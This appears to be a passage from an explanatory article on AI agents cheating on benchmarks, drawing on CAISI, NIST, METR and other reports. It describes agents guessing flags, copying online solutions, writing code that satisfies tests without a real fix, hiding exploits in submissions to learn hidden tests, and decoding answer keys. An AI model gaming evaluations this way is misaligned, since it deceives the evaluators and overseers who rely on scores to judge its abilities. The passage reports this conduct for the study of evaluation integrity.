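Agents also guess when the grader gives them almost no information. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its evaluation records for cheating and published the results in late 2025. One of its tests was Cybench, a set of hacking challenges in which the agent must find and submit a secret string called a flag. All 14 models tried at least once to guess a flag by combining words from the challenge, and some did so in most of their attempts, but they never succeeded.

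A wrong guess at a flag rules out only one string, because the reply doesn't show whether the guess was close. Even a flag of ten random lowercase letters has 1.4 × 10¹⁴ possible values, whereas one informative reply is enough to recover a binary label.

### Agents that read the answers or attacked the grader

Most reported cheating by AI agents does not use scores to recover labels. CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 solved Cybench challenges using solutions posted online in three cases, and that the older o3 did so in one. On a software repair benchmark of about 500 tasks, o4-mini passed five by writing code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the problem. According to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. Blocking Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, lowered their performance by about 15 percent.

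METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on long software tasks, some of which accept intermediate submissions. The model hid exploits in these submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. This resembled a query attack because the model made repeated submissions to learn about a secret, but the information came from code that ran where it shouldn't have, so rounding or withholding the score would have made no difference. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks of about 11 hours half the time if cheating counted as failure, and tasks of more than 270 hours if it counted as success, but considered neither figure robust.

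*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects many more examples from that year. In one audit of 731 attempts at a coding benchmark, the reviewing model classified 63 percent of the successes as having retrieved a known solution. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark it was taking and tried to find and decode the answer key online, succeeding twice and failing sixteen times. Rogero describes no case in which an agent inferred hidden answers from a series of scores.

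That may be because agents usually have something easier to try. Inferring labels from scores makes sense when an agent can submit individual predictions, gets a precise score back, and has no access to the answers or the grading code. Wen and colleagues had created those conditions. In many other evaluations, agents submit a program or a single final answer instead, and they have internet access. In some other experiments, agents can read the labels. *Chasing the Public Score* (2026) describes a test of two coding agents with 200 evaluation examples whose labels the agents could read, and another 200 that stayed hidden. For up to ten rounds, a simulated user reported the public score and asked for a better one. An agent could get a perfect public score by using the labels in the file, without having to infer them.

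The low number of known cases also depends on what records investigators can search. CAISI and Chen and colleagues found cheating by searching the agents' records, which show commands and often reasoning. CAISI had people check the successful cases its software flagged, and warned that the software may have missed others. A competition host has no such records and sees only the submissions. A long run of files that differ in a single row would be easy to spot, but a few hundred lists of apparently poor predictions might pass for a beginner's work.
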